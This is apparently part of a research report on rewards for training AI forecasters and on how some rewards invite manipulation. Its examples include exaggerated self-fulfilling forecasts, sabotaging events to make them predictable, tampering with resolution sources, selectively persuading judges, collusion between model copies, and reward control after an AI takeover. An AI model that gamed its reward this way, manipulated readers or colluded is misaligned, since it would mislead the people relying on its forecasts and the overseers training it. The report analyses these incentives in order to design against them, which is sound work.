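| Forecaster | After the news | A month later | Total squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% or 40% | 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Revises too much | 80% or 20% | 60% or 40% | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 | 0.01 |
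| Revises too slowly | 55% or 45% | 60% or 40% | 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who revises too much moves 13 times as far as her final forecast justifies, and her second revision is predictable because she always comes back toward 50%. The slow forecaster moves too little, so her second revision always continues in the same direction as her first. An honest forecaster can fail on a single question by chance, so the test needs many questions, preferably about unrelated events.

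Language models' answers also vary between runs, which can distort the results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to language-model agents and warns that random errors can make a rational agent seem to overreact. If each forecast has an independent error with variance σ², each revision adds an average of 2σ² to the squared movement, while the average fall in uncertainty between the first and last forecasts stays the same. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 50 revisions add 0.25, as much as a single move from 50% to certainty. Averaging several answers on each date reduces the error.

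Neither test shows whether a model reacted to the right news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) evaluates a model's revisions by comparing them with how the human crowd's forecast shifted after the same information. This comparison is more informative if the crowd reacts sensibly, but many long-range questions have no active crowd.

### Can consistency serve as a reward?

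A developer could subtract the trader's guaranteed profit from a model's reward. She could calculate this penalty the same day, even for questions about 2040. The penalty also gives the model no reason to influence the event, because the calculation doesn't use the outcome.

But a model's forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the other three, including both conditional rules. For example, if A and "B if A happens" are each 50%, "A and B" should be 25%. A model can pass all ten by making up one detailed future and treating it as certain. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

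Tests of revisions have the same weakness. A model that never changes its forecast passes both tests while the question is open, because there are no revisions to predict and no movement to explain. Adding the outcome as the last "forecast" catches most constant forecasts, but not a constant forecast of 50%. In that case, the squared movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.25 whatever the outcome. Andrews therefore recommends using consistency to supplement other training signals, not as an objective by itself.

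Making forecasts consistent afterwards improves them only a little. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, changing these to 45% and 55% improves their average Brier score by 0.0025, whichever outcome occurs. But if the event happens, the Brier score of the first forecast worsens from 0.25 to about 0.30. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts its answers to make them consistent. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. They warn that training could make consistency stop indicating accuracy, and suggest having a second model search for questions on which the first will contradict itself.

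*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reasoning behind inconsistent forecasts helps to show which one to change. GPT-5.1 used news searches to forecast answers to ForecastBench questions and to related questions written by another model. The researchers then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to revise each group of about seven forecasts after reading them and GPT-5.1's reasoning. The training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy on the ForecastBench questions (measured by Brier score), consistency among the forecasts, and closeness to GPT-5.1's forecasts.

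On 1,587 later questions, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares this method with versions that each leave out one part, and with two simpler methods. Changes are relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are better.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of "must add up to 100%" | Violations of "A implies B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
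| No inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| No related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts, no training | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

The penalty made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate, since removing it changed the Brier score only by a small amount that could easily be chance. Most of the accuracy came from training on outcomes with access to the reasoning. Consistency is still useful to someone who must act on several related forecasts at once. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 when the questions asked about the opposite events, so a user's wording affected the quality of the answer. Training reduced the score on the opposite questions to 0.141.

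A penalty on revisions has had a similar effect outside forecasting. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its probabilities drifted over the first five or so answers, though it had received no new information. When they trained the model to keep its probabilities steady on average, the drift shrank and accuracy didn't fall. The score from He and colleagues could also be used for training, as they suggest, but they haven't tried it.

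A developer could copy Yuan and colleagues' design for long-range questions, using the Brier score where outcomes exist and the inconsistency penalty everywhere else. But the consistency rules would transfer little of what the model learns from outcomes to the questions that lack them. Suppose training teaches the model that a Mars landing before 2028 has a 1% chance. The deadline rule then allows any forecast from 1% to 100% for a landing before 2037. The conditional rules link the two forecasts more closely, but only through the chance of a landing between 2028 and 2036 if there has been none before. No outcome is available to test that chance, so the model can forecast either 25% or 80% for a landing before 2037 and satisfy the rules by adjusting the chance to match.

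## When does a reward for accuracy encourage manipulation?

A penalty for inconsistency depends only on the model's own forecasts. Other rewards depend on an outcome, its official record, or the opinions of other forecasters and judges. A forecaster may be able to change any of these. *Manipulation* means raising a score by changing one of them instead of by forecasting better.

### Making events easier to predict

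Under the reward 1 − (p − y)², an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 for an event with a 50% chance, but 0.91 for an event with a 90% or 10% chance. She therefore has a reason to push an event in whichever direction is easier. If she gives a product launch a 40% chance of succeeding, sabotaging it is probably easier than helping it succeed. Calibration tests would not detect this, because her forecasts would be both honest and accurate.

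Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for scores that never reward harm, such as a terrorist attack that somebody has forecast. One solution is to subtract a point if the attack happens. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, because the deduction doesn't depend on the report. An honest forecaster now expects

1 − p(1 − p) − p = (1 − p)²,

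which only falls as an attack becomes more likely. Once she has reported r, she receives 1 − r² if there is no attack and −(1 − r)² if there is one, so she can never gain from an attack.

Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of this protection relative to an ordinary method grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. In a market that uses Hanson's rule, most payments between traders cancel out. But each trader who could profit from an attack needs a separate payment to offset that profit, so the total grows with the number of such traders.

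Some forecasters control the event directly. Suppose a worker expects a job to take either two days or six, with equal probability. If she loses the square of her prediction error, her best honest prediction is four days, which costs her 4 points either way. She can avoid any loss by predicting six days and, if she finishes early, pretending to work until the sixth. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, derive scores that remove this incentive. If no job takes more than ten days, one of them is

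2xz − z² − 20x,

where z is the predicted number of days and x the actual number. Predicting four days and working promptly now scores −64 on average, while predicting six and stalling scores −84. Each day of delay costs at least as much as the worker could gain from a closer match.

Both remedies require someone to decide in advance which outcome is better. That is easy for attacks and deadlines, but not for thousands of questions about elections and companies. Taking points from a model after an attack also gives it an incentive to prevent attacks by any means available.

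### Forecasts that change the event by being read

A forecaster who can't act on an event directly may still influence it through her readers. Suppose a higher forecast attracts more investment, so that publishing a probability of p makes the event's actual probability 0.4 + 0.4p.

| Published forecast | Event's resulting probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.600 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.750 |
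| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.778 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.792 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.800 |

A forecast of 66.7% is the only one that is still correct once people have read it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a forecast a *fixed point* and use it as their standard of honesty. But the expected reward is highest for a forecast of 100%, even though the event then has only an 80% chance of happening.

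A small exaggeration can improve the score. Raising the forecast from 66.7% to 70% raises the event's probability to 68%. The forecast is then two points too high, which lowers the score by 0.0004, but the event has become more predictable, which raises it by 0.0046. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards inaccurate reports in some situations. If the way forecasts influence events varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes. Under the log score, the best report in the example is about 82%, and the event then has a 73% chance. The distortion is smaller because a forecast of 100% risks an unlimited penalty.

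The distortion also depends on the forecast's influence. Under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the event's resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 50, or 20 percentage points, which equals the actual gap when the report is 100%. If publishing a forecast ten points higher raised the event's probability by only half a point, the gap could not exceed 2.5 points. A little-known model can therefore gain little by exaggerating, while a model that governments and investors consult may gain a lot.

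For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing the scoring rule can make the gap as small as desired, but the rules that achieve this are impractical. In the example, keeping the gap below one point would require penalising an error near 67% several hundred times as heavily as the same error near 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

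Some events have several fixed points, which are forecasts that turn out to be correct after people react to them. In one example, a newspaper forecasts a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The 10% and 90% forecasts both earn an expected Brier reward of 0.91, while 60% earns 0.76, so the reward doesn't distinguish a fairly safe bank from one that will probably fail. If the newspaper can also exaggerate, its best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely and earns 0.946, compared with 0.919 for a forecast of 0%.

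Arun describes a similar danger among AI companies. Several companies ask a model whether their competitors will remain cautious over the next six months. The model forecasts that most will speed up, each company decides it can't risk being the only slow one, and the forecast comes true.

Other forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose a forecast above 50% leads a government to impose social distancing that prevents a COVID-19 outbreak, while a lower forecast leads to no action and an outbreak. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that every possible forecast is then wrong. The paper cites a COVID-19 forecasting project that kept to short horizons, at which unknown policy changes would make little difference. A ten-year forecast gives people far more time to react.

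### Why past events are safer to train on

A forecast made in December 2026 cannot change who became prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025. A developer who trains a model on that question scores every answer against the same outcome, so one answer can score better than another only by being closer to that outcome.

An open question can work in nearly the same way. Suppose publishing a forecast of 50% gives the event a 60% chance. The developer scores the model's published and unpublished answers against the same outcome, so over many similar questions, training moves the forecast toward 60%. Publishing 60% raises the probability to 64%, publishing 64% raises it to 65.6%, and the forecast eventually settles at 66.7%, where it matches the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training of this kind leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, because each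 update is calculated as if the forecast didn't affect the event's probability.

The incentive to manipulate appears when different forecasts lead to different outcomes. Suppose the developer publishes a separate forecast for each of a thousand similar projects, and each project's investors read its forecast. Years later, she reinforces the forecasts that scored best. Forecasts of 100% scored 0.800 on average and honest ones 0.778, so training favours exaggeration, even if nobody understands why those forecasts did better. She can also end up favouring exaggeration without further training if she deploys several models and keeps the one with the best record.

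Training only on past events doesn't reward manipulation, because forecasts can't change those events, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't attempt manipulation later. A model might learn to report its best estimate, or it might learn to do whatever raises its score. Both give the same answers about past events, so those answers don't show which one the model learned. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a model that learned to raise its score could start to use its influence once it knows that its forecasts can affect the outcome.

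### Tampering with the answer

A forecaster's score depends on the official answer, which may be easier to change than the event itself. On two evenings in April 2026, the temperature readings at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly jumped by 4°C and 5°C. Polymarket used the readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), people bet about $1.4 million on those two days' temperatures, more than twice the usual amount on each day. On 15 April, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C.

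France's weather service complained to the police about tampering, and Polymarket switched to readings from another airport. NPR (2026) reported that the trader deleted the account, and that people on online forums suspected someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Neither report names a culprit. Pilots and air traffic controllers at the original airport rely on the same weather station, so tampering to win a bet could have endangered aircraft.

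In November 2025, an online map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed a Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened. Polymarket relied on the map to settle a bet on the city's capture, and the bet paid out before the false advance was removed, according to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The timing suggests a motive but doesn't prove that the person who edited the map had placed a bet. The Institute for the Study of War, which makes the map, has since begun to mark it during editing, according to its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*.

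People can also pressure whoever reports the event. An Israeli journalist said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes, according to Insurance Journal.

In August 2026, Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather markets. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, notes that people have little control over the weather. But the Paris case suggests that they have much more control over a thermometer, so a second source of data helps most if it doesn't depend on the same instruments.

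Tampering affects honest forecasters too. A forecaster who suspects that somebody will heat the thermometer gets the best expected score by forecasting the false reading, because that will be the official answer. Similarly, a model trained on official answers learns to forecast those answers, including their errors. Arun gives the example of asking a model which method will be best at detecting dangerous AI systems. If the developers judge the methods on AI systems that they deliberately made dangerous, the model earns its reward by naming the method that does best on those, even though that method might miss systems that nobody made dangerous on purpose.

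### Who will control the reward in 2040?

The correct answer to a question about 2040 affects training only if somebody records it honestly and uses it to calculate the reward. A model that expects somebody else to control the reward by then has a reason to give the forecast that person would reward.

Arun applies this to forecasts of an AI takeover. If hostile AI systems seize control, they may also control the computers that calculate rewards. A model that seeks reward could therefore give the forecast those systems would reward, even if it expects a takeover. A chain of short-term forecasts doesn't solve this, because a distorted last forecast would distort all the earlier ones.

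Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any takeover. For the takeover itself, developers could ask about earlier warning signs, such as the failure of systems meant to keep AI under control. These signs must appear early enough for developers to calculate the reward, train the model, and stay in charge for some time afterwards. If a takeover followed immediately, hostile systems could reverse the training, and a model that predicted this would have little reason to forecast honestly.

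### Misleading other forecasters and judges

A forecaster whose score depends on other people's forecasts can gain by influencing those forecasts. Earlier traders in a self-resolving market may try to push the last forecast toward certainty, and copies of a model may learn to collude. Ordinary tournaments, which score forecasts against real outcomes, also reward some kinds of deception because forecasters care how their scores compare with others'.

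The most common tactic is to withhold information from other forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said he had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better for him not to share. A forecaster could also open extra accounts and make bad forecasts with them to improve her own score relative to the average.

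In 2017, Delphi Analytica published a fake poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending at 70. Someone who knew that the poll was fake could have bought cheaply while others were selling. Sempere and Lawsen quote reporting that the pollsters may have mainly wanted to fool journalists, so profit may not have been the motive.

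The scoring rule partly determines whether forecasters who report more than once gain by hiding early evidence. Ban studied two forecasters whose evidence follows a normal distribution. Immediate honesty was their best strategy under the log score if their evidence was not too closely correlated, but it was never the best strategy under the Brier score. Rewarding everyone according to the group's final forecast would give them all a reason to share information eventually, but it would also reward people who contributed nothing.

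When a judge grades a model's answer on the same day, the model can gain by influencing the judge, even without lying. Suppose ten facts bear on a question. Five of them each double the odds of a Yes, the other five each halve them, and all ten together support a forecast of 50%. A model that lists only the first five can make a Yes look 97% likely, or 32 to 1. A judge who checks every statement would find no errors, so she also has to search for what the model left out.

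### Prizes for first place

A contest that rewards only the winner encourages exaggeration, even if the organiser ranks people by a proper score. Suppose one forecaster knows that an event has a 30% chance, while her only rival knows nothing and believes 50%. The prize goes to whoever is closer to the outcome, with ties broken at random. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports 0% and her rival picks 0% or 100% at random. Neither reports what they believe, and the informed forecaster wins 60% of the time.

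Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities faced 30 opponents. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her answers. With about ten questions, she had much less to gain from distorting any one answer.

Adding questions to a contest doesn't always make forecasters honest. Monroe and colleagues describe a contest in which the best forecaster knows that each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance, while everyone else says about 50%. If she reports honestly, she wins only when more than 70% of the events go the way she considers likely. If she moderates her forecasts to 30% and 70%, that threshold falls to 60%. With 32 or more questions, she is almost certain to win even if she is honest, so moderating gains her very little, but she still has no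 reason to report her real beliefs. Contests can work better when the leaders are evenly matched. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about who is better and how the events will turn out.

A developer could create such a contest by accident if she trains a model only on the best-scoring of its eight answers to each question. If an event has a 70% chance, the highest of the eight forecasts scores best 70% of the time, even if that forecast is 100%. Comparing every answer's score with the group's average, as in standard forecast training, avoids this problem.

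For human tournaments, Sempere and Lawsen recommend drawing the winner by lottery and giving better forecasters more tickets. If a good score earns too few extra tickets, forecasters have little reason to work hard, and if it earns too many, they have a reason to exaggerate again.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody has read

A forecast can't influence an event through its readers if nobody reads it until the event is over. A developer could ask a model 1,000 questions, publish 950 of the forecasts, and keep a random 50 sealed until their events are over. She would then reward the model only for the accuracy of the sealed forecasts. If the model can't tell which forecasts are sealed, it gets the most reward by reporting how likely each event would be if nobody read the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI systems that only answer questions took this general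 approach of asking for predictions about worlds the system can't influence.

The published forecasts could then be wrong because people read them. Suppose an event has a 50% chance if nobody sees the forecast, but publishing a forecast of p changes its probability to 0.4 + 0.4p. The model reports 50%, and publishing that raises the probability to 60%. This error is harmless if readers hardly react, but in that case there was little incentive to manipulate them.

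Sealing a forecast is also difficult when the model is widely used. If thousands of people ask the same model about Mars, they will see nearly the same forecast that the developer locked in her safe. To keep it secret, she would have to stop the model from answering the question for anyone, perhaps for ten years. Even then, a model that can act in other ways, such as by sending emails or trading, could still influence the outcome, and sealing wouldn't protect the thermometer.

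Boeken and colleagues discuss avoiding this problem in published forecasts by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. For example, a model could forecast COVID-19 cases with and without social distancing. If the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision about distancing, both numbers can be correct whatever the government decides. But an ordinary proper score then gives the model a reason to influence that decision.

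### Competing for a fixed total

Hudson illustrates this problem with a decision-maker who wants to choose the action most likely to succeed. Action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has 25%. If the model reports both honestly, she chooses A, and the model's expected log score is −0.693. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance, she chooses B, and the forecast for A is never tested. The model is then scored only on its honest forecast for B, and its expected score rises to −0.562 because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's.

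Hudson's solution is to have at least two models forecast every action and to reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. A model no longer gains by making an event more predictable, because that improves the other models' scores too. The decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast. If one model understates A's chance as 20% and the other honestly forecasts 50%, she still chooses A. The first model then loses 0.223 points on average, and the other gains the same amount.

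Hudson proves that under this arrangement the decision-maker chooses the best action in every equilibrium, and that only competition for a fixed total makes this possible. In a simple simulated environment, this training prevented manipulation. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster than just taking away the incentive did.

Standard forecast training with GRPO is already much like Hudson's scoring. If all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome, their advantages equal Hudson's scores up to a constant factor, provided the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This explains why training on a shared outcome doesn't reward the model for changing that outcome.

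Competition between models does not always prevent manipulation. Hudson's main proof assumes that all the models know the true probabilities. When forecasters have different information, competition gives them a reason to hide it, as it does for the leaders on Metaculus. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake, and then no rival gains by correcting it. A fixed total reward removes the incentive to influence an outcome only when the rivals gain equally. A model that forecast 90% when its rival forecast 50% still gains if it can make the event happen.

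Boeken and colleagues propose removing predictability from the score, so that it depends only on the gap between the forecast p and the event's true probability. If an event could happen twice under identical conditions, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) would do this, because its average is the square of that gap, however uncertain the event is. But this product can't be calculated for an event that can happen only once, such as the first Mars landing.

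### Keeping forecasts away from people who can act

A developer can also limit who sees the forecasts. If only a few researchers read them, the forecasts will have little influence on events, so the best-scoring report will be close to the honest one. But people mostly want forecasts so they can act on them. Sempere and Lawsen quote a book by Tetlock that recommends putting forecasts on the desks of decision-makers, including the president of the United States.

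Limiting what the model itself can do has fewer drawbacks. A model that only writes forecasts can influence events only through its readers, while one that also trades, negotiates or runs a company's software can act on them directly. Arun thinks the problem is much harder if a model acts in the world between its forecasts, but also that using it only for forecasting could make it much less useful.

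A developer could also publish the forecasts but never use the outcomes to train models or choose between them. This removes the reward for influencing outcomes, as long as the model predicts that they won't be used. But the developer gives up the outcomes most useful for long-range training, which are those that arrive years after the forecast.

### What each reward depends on

| Training signal | What the reward depends on | Who could influence it |
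|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of past events | Answers already on record when the model forecasts | People who choose the questions or record the answers, but not the model through its forecast |
| Outcomes of future events | The event, its official record, and whoever calculates the reward | Readers who act on the forecast, people with access to the data source, future controllers of the training, and the model if it can act |
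| The model's own later forecasts | The next forecast, and finally the outcome | The later model, whoever selects its evidence, and anyone who can influence the final outcome or reward |
| Current market prices | What traders will pay | Large traders, people who spread false news, and the model if traders read its forecasts |
| A self-resolving market | The last forecast or forecasts | The last traders, and earlier traders who mislead them |
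| Peer scores among people | Other people's reports | Participants who agree on answers or share an irrelevant cue |
| Peer scores among models | Other models' answers and, in some methods, an expert model's predictions | Copies that learn together, and the developer who chooses the models |
| A judge's grade | The judge's opinion of the answer | The model, through persuasive writing and selective evidence |
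| First place in a contest | The outcomes and everyone's scores | Rivals who withhold or invent evidence, and anyone who can influence the outcomes |
| A penalty for inconsistency | The model's own set of forecasts | The model, by giving consistent but uninformative answers, and whoever writes the questions |
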